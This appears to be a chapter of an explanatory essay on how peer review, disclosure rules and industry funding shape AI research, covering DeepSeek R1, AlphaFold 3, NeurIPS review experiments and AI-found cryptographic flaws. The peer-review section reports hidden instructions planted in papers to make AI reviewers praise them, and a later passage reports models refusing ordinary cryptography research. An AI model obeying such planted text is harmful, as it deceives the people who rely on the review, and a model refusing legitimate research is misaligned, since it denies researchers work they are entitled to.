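Suppose four of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, in this way without worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on an American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The final R1 also learned from such examples.

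DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a 22-page preprint. Eight referees then reviewed the paper for *Nature*, which published it with an 83-page supplement. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted in Scientific American. In response to the referees, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human.

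The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) also gave the first figure for the cost of training R1, $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers R1-Zero, the creation of training examples and the final model. It leaves out the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model, so it is less than 5 per cent of the two costs combined. It also appears to leave out failed experiments, several of which DeepSeek describes in the supplement, including attempts to train two smaller models that never improved much.

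The new information about data is more useful to other researchers and, though partial, is unusual among AI developers. DeepSeek listed about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles that it used for trial-and-error training, and described how it checked the answers. It also reported that, in an attempt to keep test questions out of the training data, it deleted any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admitted that this method can't catch a paraphrased question, so tests published before 2024 may still give inflated scores.

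### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have made R1 a much less impressive achievement. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by those models.

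DeepSeek also reported an experiment that bears on the accusation. It used a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so the small model could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. After DeepSeek trained the model by trial and error, it solved 22.3 per cent of the problems in the 2024 mathematics contest. Alibaba's own version, trained to follow instructions, solved 7.9 per cent.

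This is good evidence that the method works without copying, but it can't show what DeepSeek did when it trained R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't copied. He was reassured mainly by other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work, which suggested that DeepSeek had no need to copy. Anyone could make such attempts without the referees because DeepSeek had published its recipe.

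### What the referees did not settle

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They warned that users could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning made such plans more workable. They rated R1 much safer with DeepSeek's risk control system, which screens the model's answers. But that system runs on DeepSeek's own service, so people who download the model have to add their own screening, which someone seeking instructions for a bomb won't do.

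Some of the human-like wording also remained. The published paper still describes an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its work, and still praises the "power and beauty" of the training method. DeepSeek is more careful in the supplement, where readers of the main paper could easily miss the caveats. It says that R1's vivid style of thinking mostly reflects choices by its engineers, who had found that users liked first-person reasoning, and that the style could lead people to trust the model too much.

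Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, also refereed the paper. He praised DeepSeek for its openness, but told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the model's written "thoughts" may not correspond to how it solves a problem. DeepSeek rewarded the final answer, so every step toward a correct answer, including dead ends, earned the same credit. Kambhampati also thinks that a fixed test can't show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. The paper passed review despite his doubts about what many readers will conclude from it.

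A harsher critic, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that DeepSeek's paper says too little about where the training data came from, whether it was biased and whether DeepSeek had the right to use it. The critic also objects that the safety tests were static, while malicious users keep inventing new attacks, and that DeepSeek never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. The complaint about data is fair for the base model, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from sources it describes as web pages and e-books. But it is a little too broad, since DeepSeek names the websites from which it took thousands of programming problems. DeepSeek has released samples of R1's training data but not the full set.

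All these improvements came late, because by the time the paper appeared, R1 had been public for eight months and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. If a referee had found a serious danger, DeepSeek could have described it in the paper but could not have recalled those copies.

DeepSeek wanted the prestige of *Nature*, which gave the referees leverage to ask for more detail. Much of what it disclosed also served its interests. The low training cost was good publicity, and the answers about OpenAI helped defend it against a damaging accusation. DeepSeek gained little by admitting that R1 was only moderately safe, so that admission is better evidence that organised scepticism had some influence on the company. DeepSeek also had fewer secrets to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because it had already given the model away.

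"Other firms should do the same," Sun said, but none of the other leading developers appears to have put its main model through a journal's review since. Companies do submit related work. In January 2026, *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a very hard test by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and many contributors. Reviewers of a test can judge whether its questions are sound, but they do not check what a company says about a model evaluated on it. DeepMind has also published specialised systems in *Nature*, such as AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, but the companies rely on system cards for their flagship models.

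### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, described in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including some drugs. This time DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs did not release the code. They gave readers pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run, and a website where they could make up to ten predictions a day.

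*Nature*'s policy asked authors to make their code promptly available to readers. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center who refereed the paper, had asked for the code several times during the review. Within a week of publication, he and nine other scientists sent the journal an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). They argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that nobody could then be sure it matched the original. The website was no substitute for the code, because it allowed only ten predictions a day, and a scientist would need 100 days to test the model on 1,000 examples. It also did not accept new drug-like molecules, although one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how these behave.

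The letter's most pointed complaint was that DeepMind had disclosed about as much as a company would in an announcement on its own website, but had received a scientific journal's approval for it. Wankowicz and colleagues objected to *Nature* applying its rules unequally, not to companies making money from their inventions.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal sometimes accepts a paper without open code, after weighing factors such as biosecurity, and then works with the authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature* added that publishing research from private companies helps spread knowledge that might otherwise stay hidden.

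Biosecurity is a serious reason to withhold code, but DeepMind had given a commercial one. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the open letter, made this point in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*. He also noted that when DeepMind worried about misuse of an earlier model, AlphaMissense, it published the code and withheld only parts of the trained model, so other scientists could examine the method without getting a finished tool.

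After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic announced on X that they would release the model for academic use within six months. By 28 May, the letter had more than 1,000 signatures. In November 2024, DeepMind published the code for non-commercial use, as promised, and began giving the model's parameters to academics who applied for them. By then, companies including Baidu and Chai Discovery had built similar models, so the pseudocode was enough for a well-funded competitor to build one in several months.

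A referee's request had failed, and so had the journal's written policy, because the editors were free to waive it. Public criticism from the scientists DeepMind hoped would use AlphaFold seems to have led the company to release the model for academic use. The timing strongly suggests this but doesn't prove it, since DeepMind may have been planning an academic release anyway. DeepMind also gave up less than it would have with full openness, because drug companies still needed its permission to use the model commercially.

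*Nature* had its own reasons to be flexible about code sharing. The paper was certain to attract many readers and citations, and another journal might have accepted it on the same terms. A small university group that refused to share its code would have had much less bargaining power.

### When two committees judge the same papers

A journal like *Nature* can spend months on one paper. Most AI research goes through conferences instead, and NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent conference decisions are. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two committees, neither of which knew what the other had decided.

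The committees disagreed about 43 of the papers, or 26 per cent. That sounds tolerable until we consider how few papers each committee accepted. If each had accepted a share p of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on a share

2p(1 − p)

of them. With p at 22.5 per cent, that is 35 per cent. The committees did better than a lottery, but not by a great deal. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about 57 per cent.

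NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. Two committees each judged 882 papers and disagreed about 203 of them, or 23 per cent. One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Decisions were already fairly arbitrary in the first experiment, and the conference's growth did not seem to have made them more so.

Committees agree more about weak papers than about strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence later checked citations of the 2014 papers and found no clear relationship between reviewers' quality scores and citations among the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Failing to identify good papers matters less for checking a company's claims, because a reader mainly wants reviewers to catch unsound work. But the experiments measured whether committees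 agreed on a decision, and two committees can agree on a paper while both miss the same error.

Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. Suppose a mediocre paper has an even chance of acceptance at each conference. If its authors submit it to three in turn, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The company can then tell customers that the paper passed peer review and not mention the rejections. A company with plenty of staff can keep resubmitting, although a long delay may make the result worthless in such a fast-moving field.

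### Too many papers and too many chatbots

The conferences have grown much larger since these experiments. NeurIPS had about 1,700 submissions in 2014, less than a tenth of its 2025 total. ICLR received about 19,500 for its 2026 meeting, up from roughly 11,600 a year earlier. The number of experienced reviewers has not grown as fast, so conferences rely more on students and often require authors who submit papers to review other people's.

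Some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. According to Academica's *A call for guidelines on using ChatGPT in peer review responsibly*, James Zou of Stanford University warned that reviews written this way often lack depth and overlook errors. Zou and his colleagues estimated that AI had written or heavily altered between 7 and 17 per cent of the text in reviews at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share has probably risen since. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, judged that about 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes and Pangram benefits from the publicity, but even half that figure would mean thousands of reviews.

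Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' use of AI. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints containing instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments, hidden in white or tiny text. The organisers of ICML called the practice scientific misconduct. To detect AI use by reviewers for its 2026 conference, ICML hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot include particular phrases in its review. The phrases appeared in reviews by about 500 people who had agreed not to use AI, and ICML rejected the papers those people had submitted.

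This punishment works because reviewers are also authors who want the conference to accept their papers. It gives them a reason to obey the rule, but it can't make them read a paper carefully. GPTZero, another company that sells detection software, found more than 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. A reviewer can check a citation in a minute with a search engine, but checking whether a company compared its model fairly with a competitor's takes far longer, and the reviewer may lack the means to do it.

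Reviewers also depend on anonymity, especially if they hope to work for one of the companies whose papers they judge. In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, the website many AI conferences use, let people look up the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR responded by reversing the score changes reviewers had made during discussion and assigning new area chairs. Some reviewers may be more cautious about criticising a powerful laboratory now that they have seen how easily their names could be exposed.

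Banning AI from peer review may not be the best response. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that conferences with so many submissions may need AI review, but that developers of reviewing tools should state what they assume about scientific quality. Researchers will soon learn what a tool rewards. If it favours papers with many large experiments, for example, it will favour companies with the most computing power, and university groups may abandon questions that smaller experiments could have answered.

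Some conferences have tried using AI openly in peer review. AAAI gave papers submitted to its 2026 meeting an extra review, clearly labelled as AI-written and without a score, alongside the human reviews. At ICLR in 2025, Zou and other researchers ran a randomised trial in which AI suggested ways to make reviews clearer and more specific. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Using AI to help reviewers explain their criticisms seems better than having it come up with the criticisms itself.

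Doubts about peer review extend well beyond AI conferences. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) treats the usefulness of peer review and its ability to survive as contentious questions for science as a whole. Training courses and checklists for reviewers have had disappointing results in other fields, so better instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problems at AI conferences.

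### What a referee cannot check

Even a careful referee with plenty of time would find some claims that only the company can verify. DeepSeek's R1 is an easy case because anyone can download the model, but several of the main claims about it depend on things DeepSeek has not released.

| Claim about R1 | What a referee would need | Could a referee get it? |
|---|---|---|
| It scores highly on maths and coding tests | The model | Yes |
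| Memorised questions did not inflate the scores | The training data | No, though newer tests help |
| Trial and error improved its reasoning | The recipe and enough chips | Mostly on smaller models |
| Training cost $294,000 | DeepSeek's records of chip use | No |
| It did not learn from copied OpenAI reasoning | The training data and its history | No |

Newer tests help because a model can't have memorised questions written after it was trained. DeepSeek included results from recent mathematics contests for this reason. But this only works for abilities that people keep writing new tests for.

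Repeating the training would be the most convincing check, but hardly any referee could do it. DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 specify 16 H800 chips. Even if a university could train the model on that many, the 147,000 hours of chip time would take more than a year. The university would also need the full set of training problems, which DeepSeek didn't release, although it did release the base model.

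With a closed model, referees would struggle even with the first row of the table. They could send questions to the company's servers, but the company could see the questions, and it might have replaced the model by the time the paper appeared. Outside evaluators sometimes get deeper access under a contract with the company, but a journal's anonymous referees can't easily sign one. Mathematics is an exception, since a computer can check a formal proof without access to the model that found it.

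Referees judge much of a company's paper by whether it is plausible and consistent. They can notice that a comparison leaves out the strongest competitor, or that a graph doesn't support the sentence beneath it, but they can't see results the company chose not to report.

### Better than the company's own word?

Even so, defenders of peer review can argue that publishing in *Nature* led DeepSeek to provide a description of the training data, a safety report with an unflattering result and a direct answer about OpenAI. Otherwise, people would have had a 22-page preprint and whatever else the company chose to post. Tunstall similarly told *Scientific American* that without a norm of sharing this much, it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

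R1's claims seem to deserve more trust because eight experts questioned them, even if the experts could not test every part. Review did less for AlphaFold 3, whose readers got roughly what a company website would have given them, plus *Nature*'s endorsement. Imperfect review can do harm if people assume "peer reviewed" means that somebody ran the code.

Publishing the referees' reports would reduce that risk, because readers could see which claims the referees challenged and how the company answered. DeepSeek chose to publish the reports on its paper, which it submitted in February 2025, when this was still optional. Nature (2025) made publication of the reports automatic for papers submitted from 16 June that year. Under that rule, readers of the AlphaFold 3 paper would probably have learned from the reports on the day the paper came out, rather than from an open letter, that Dunbrack's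 requests for the code were never met.

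## Can publication rules restrain dangerous research?

Peer reviewers check whether a paper is correct and complete. They rarely ask whether people would be safer if it went unpublished, and the scientific norm of communalism gives them no reason to, because it calls for sharing all findings, including harmful ones. Since 2019, AI researchers have tried several rules for deciding when to withhold a result. The hardest cases so far came in 2026, when AI models began to find flaws in the codes that protect online data.

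### When sharing helps and when it hurts

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, supports restricting publication when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, but it also says AI research should remain "open and accessible to all". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out this conflict in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

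Openness lets other researchers find mistakes and build on a result, and lets people who defend against misuse study the threats they face. Secrecy can leave control of AI with a few wealthy companies and countries. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that openness gives outsiders the view of a laboratory's projects that they need to hold it to account.

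Criminals, hostile governments and commercial rivals can all read published papers. If a company publishes a better training method, its competitors can catch up, and the company may then rush its safety tests to stay ahead. Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent such a race, because a company that can't see its rivals' work may assume they are further along than they are.

Whittlestone and Ovadya think that most people in this argument value both openness and caution but disagree about the facts: whether misuse is a greater danger than concentrated power, whether withholding a result achieves anything if another group will soon release it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. If they will arrive soon, the field should practise being careful before it has to be. In 2019 the timing was guesswork, but the cryptography findings of 2026 support those who wanted to practise.

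Shevlane and Dafoe ask a narrower question, which is whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose that N criminal groups could use a method if they read about it, and that M of them would discover it anyway. Suppose also that defenders can stop a share s of all attacks, but only if they read the paper. In this simplified version of their framework, publication reduces harm when

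N(1 − s) < M

If six out of ten groups would find the method anyway, publication is worthwhile only if defenders can stop more than 40 per cent of attacks. Publishing leaves the equivalent of two successful groups instead of six if defenders can stop 80 per cent, but eight if they can stop only 20 per cent.

The value of s varies widely between fields. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically, so s is close to 1. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. For nuclear weapons, s is close to zero, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

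Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers were borrowing their rules from software security, where openness usually improves security. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be disruptive for everyone to stop. Software that detects AI output may not help much either, because attackers can use the same detector to discard whatever it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make people less secure in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not count its other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that made people less secure could still be worth publishing.

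They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Every laboratory could say this about every other. They suggested that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

A company can also publish only part of its work, and the part it releases determines who benefits. A highly skilled attacker may need only the idea, a less skilled one needs the code, and one without the money to train a model needs the trained parameters. The company can choose when to release each part and to whom.

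### What the field tried

OpenAI made the first prominent attempt with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019 it announced the model but withheld the largest versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI had imposed this restriction on itself, so nobody could penalise it for breaking it.

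Some researchers welcomed OpenAI's caution, but others thought it futile or a way to attract publicity. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show how easily an attacker could do the same. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Other developers didn't settle on OpenAI's approach. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published such a model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that this made openness more important. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that people could learn to detect it. At first the team gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked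 by email, then released them to everyone.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or there may have been little to fear. In 2026 companies still use staged release for their products. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

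In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. A poor statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but the programme chairs could reject papers on ethical grounds, and they rejected a handful. In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist that covers harmful uses and other topics. It later began rejecting papers without the checklist, though authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. By 2025 it also had hundreds of ethics reviewers.

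Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos examined a sample of the 2020 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They catalogued the harms authors mentioned, such as bias and loss of privacy, and how specific and certain the authors were about them. Their study describes what people wrote, so it can't show whether writing a statement led anyone to drop or change a project.

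Even a strict ethics reviewer has little power to contain a dangerous result, because many authors post a preprint before submitting to a conference. Rejection denies them prestige, but the method stays online.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose and discuss the possible harms of their work, and research leaders to assess harms earlier in a project and praise staff who identified them. It asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. Most of the machine-learning researchers in the 2021 survey also supported pre-publication review, a deliberate discussion of possible harm before release. But the recommendations were voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them, and no study appears to have measured their effect. NeurIPS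 does some of what the Partnership asked, but it started a year before the recommendations were published.

### HAWK and the custom of coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have an older custom called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and both sides agree on when to make it public. The delay gives those people time to work on a fix before the flaw is public, and the agreed date makes it harder for them to keep it hidden.

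Anthropic followed this custom in 2026 with HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or message is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Experts had thought recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack took 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer.

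Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with a full paper and working code. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so criminals had no target to use the code against.

Other researchers could also check the claim easily. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers keys. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to run, so nobody could test it that way. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

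Anthropic had good reasons to follow the custom besides respect for it. A flaw in HAWK doesn't help a competitor build a better chatbot, so publishing it gave away hardly any of the company's lead, and it showed off what Claude could do. Anthropic also relies on cryptography to protect its own systems. The HAWK case therefore provides very little evidence about whether a company would follow a norm that conflicts with its interests.

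Anthropic's July post ended with the harder question of what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects. Anthropic suggested that universities, governments and companies work out the answer together, and they had about four months to do so.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic's next disclosure concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of two new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 16 November the company sent its results to several outside cryptographers. They published their verdict two weeks later, on the same day as the papers, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

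The main result was an attack for quantum computers. If n is the size of each block in the lattice and k is the number of blocks, the number of steps is roughly

n^(p(k) × log n)

where p(k) is a polynomial in k. This grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. As a simplified comparison, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² when n doubles from 256 to 512. One that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

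The two standards, however, keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. CIRG estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions, making it much less efficient than older attacks that are already impractical. It expected improvements soon but still advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because the old ones are easier for a quantum computer to break.

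The review worked well as a check on accuracy. Readers who could not follow the mathematics had access to an independent assessment on the first day, and it was calmer than many of the headlines. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, uses the episode to argue that responsible communication can mean waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough need not break a working code.

CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. A failed attack gives defenders some reason to trust a code. Such results rarely become papers, and companies have little commercial reason to hide them.

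### The statement of 5 December

Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced flaws that were more dangerous because they affect codes in use today. The companies had found them separately and consulted the American government on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the codes and the exact dates of the discoveries.

| Finding | What it affects | Who heard first | What the public received |
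|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, 28 July | A proposed standard that nobody used | HAWK's designers, in June | A full paper and working code |
| Lattices, 30 November | The mathematics behind two new standards, with no practical attack | Outside cryptographers, two weeks earlier | Full papers and an independent assessment |
| Joint statement, 5 December | Some of the codes that protect the internet today | The American government | A warning without names or methods |

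Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains the difference. A fix exists for the December flaws, since the new standards use different mathematics. But no single designer can apply it, because banks, browsers, phone makers and governments all have to replace their old codes. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027. In the earlier sum, s is near zero today and will approach 1 as people switch, so a method that would be reckless to publish now may be harmless in a few years.

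Publishing a warning without the method is a sensible compromise, because defenders only need to know that they should hurry. But attackers also learn from the warning that AI can find such flaws, so a foreign intelligence agency can spend money looking for them with more confidence.

The vagueness also did harm. On the Wednesday before the joint statement, the National Security Agency, the American government's code-making and code-breaking agency, urged a faster switch to the new standards and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it and other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that bitcoin plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. People online speculated that all the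 main codes had been broken, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Many also confused the secret flaws with the published lattice results.

The companies' silence about names didn't last long either. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that on 7 December the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a very common family of codes, as an area of concern.

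Restraint in disclosure also made organised scepticism impossible, at least for anyone without access to the findings. In the HAWK case, anyone could run the attack, but in December the public had only the word of two companies and a government that the flaws were real and that nobody was in immediate danger.

### Rules that arrive after the research

Publication rules govern what a company discloses and have much less effect on which research it does. A result already exists by the time anyone decides whether to publish it. Somebody can steal it, an employee can take it to a new job, and the model that produced it can produce it again.

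Withholding a paper would offer little protection if any customer could get a chatbot to reproduce it. Besides restricting access to the findings, Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American officials had been talking privately to AI companies since the summer and asked them to pause their work on breaking codes, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for the researchers and a right to see important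 findings first. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency denied slowing AI down.

If these accounts are right, the research stopped because an intelligence agency asked. No conference, journal or professional body had tried to stop it, and Merton's norms would have given them no grounds to.

Many cryptographers think it is a mistake to stop research on breaking codes. They trust a code because many clever people have tried and failed to break it, so less of this research would give them less reason to trust codes. Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In terms of the earlier sum, her view is that M is nearly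 as large as N.

Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that restrictions imposed in the name of AI safety will cripple academic work. Colleagues told him that AI models were refusing to help with ordinary research they would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects big companies to negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers go without. If that happens, the people best placed to check the companies' claims will have worse tools than the companies do.

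Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, as hospital and university committees do for experiments on people. That could have worked for the research on HAWK, since Anthropic chose it as a target. It would work less well for general abilities. A company can cancel a project on breaking codes, but a model trained to be very good at mathematics may be good at breaking codes anyway. A review would then have to cover the decision to train the model, which is the decision a company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret.

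### Safety or commercial secrecy?

Whittlestone and Ovadya also warned that laboratories could cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. The excuse is attractive because outsiders can't easily challenge it without seeing the withheld work. It is also good advertising, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is capable. Outsiders can look at the company's other actions for evidence of its motives, which they can't observe directly.

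Anyone worried about misuse should tell the people who can prevent it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers, and both companies told the government about the December flaws. A company that cites safety but has warned nobody probably has another motive.

A company that withholds a paper because its method is dangerous should also accept limits on its products. If it still sells customers a model that will carry out the method, withholding the paper protects little besides the company's lead. Anthropic did restrict its product in December. According to Grubbs, it banned all customers from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and conceded that the safeguards might block some legitimate work. The ban is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's motives, but it was a small sacrifice, because the company expected the change to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on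 its Opus models.

Each withheld detail can be judged by how an attacker would use it. Withholding the method of attack is easy to justify, but withholding the exact dates of the discoveries is harder. The dates might help a rival government judge how difficult such flaws are to find, but they would also show how long the companies and the government knew about the flaws before warning anyone. DeepMind published AlphaMissense's code but withheld its trained parameters, and a safety reason for that choice is easier to believe than one for withholding everything.

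A safety reason for withholding research should also expire at some point, whereas a trade secret stays valuable for as long as competitors don't know it. OpenAI, for example, eventually released all of GPT-2. The December flaws will be much less dangerous once people have replaced the old codes, so the companies could promise to publish when a stated share of the internet has switched. They have announced a deadline for moving their own systems, but not for publishing the methods.

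A company that withholds a dangerous result could show it in full to a few cryptographers with no stake in its success, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers, and let them say publicly whether the danger justifies the secrecy. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. When the paper is published, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the company had not rewritten it in the meantime.

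## Do company money and citations reshape the norms themselves?

Checking a company's claims requires some outside experts who don't depend on the company. AI companies pay for a good deal of university research and supply many of the tools it uses, so they can influence the scientists who are supposed to hold them to academic norms. Research with company ties covers different topics from other research. Most of the evidence that company money changes scientists' conclusions comes from research on tobacco, drugs and sugar.

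### How influence reaches a university

A company can influence university research without asking anyone for a particular result, by giving grants to scientists whose views it already likes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose five researchers blame a product's design for some harm and five blame its users, and each publishes two papers a year. If a company funds the second five and they double their output, two thirds of the papers will blame users, although nobody has changed their mind.

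In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted past jobs and fellowships during training, 84 per cent of the professors they could classify had a financial link to these companies.

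Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 58 per cent (19 of 33) had received direct company funding, the same share as among all professors working on AI (48 of 83). That share seems worrying for a field that is meant to criticise companies, though by this measure companies were no more likely to fund ethics researchers than other AI researchers. Missing data make the overall share uncertain. It would be 29 per cent if none of the 118 unclassified professors had company funding, and 73 per cent if all of them did.

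Computing power and access to models work much like grants. A researcher who needs a company's chips, or wants to look inside a closed model, has to propose a project the company will support. In a collaboration on Facebook's effects on the 2020 American election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The independent observer called this "independence by permission".

Some scientists hold posts in both academia and industry. The Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry, has had a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia on its faculty. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that the institute has said little about its funders' ethical problems, though they can't show that money is the reason. One of them had received money from the institute and interned at Google, so such ties don't always prevent criticism.

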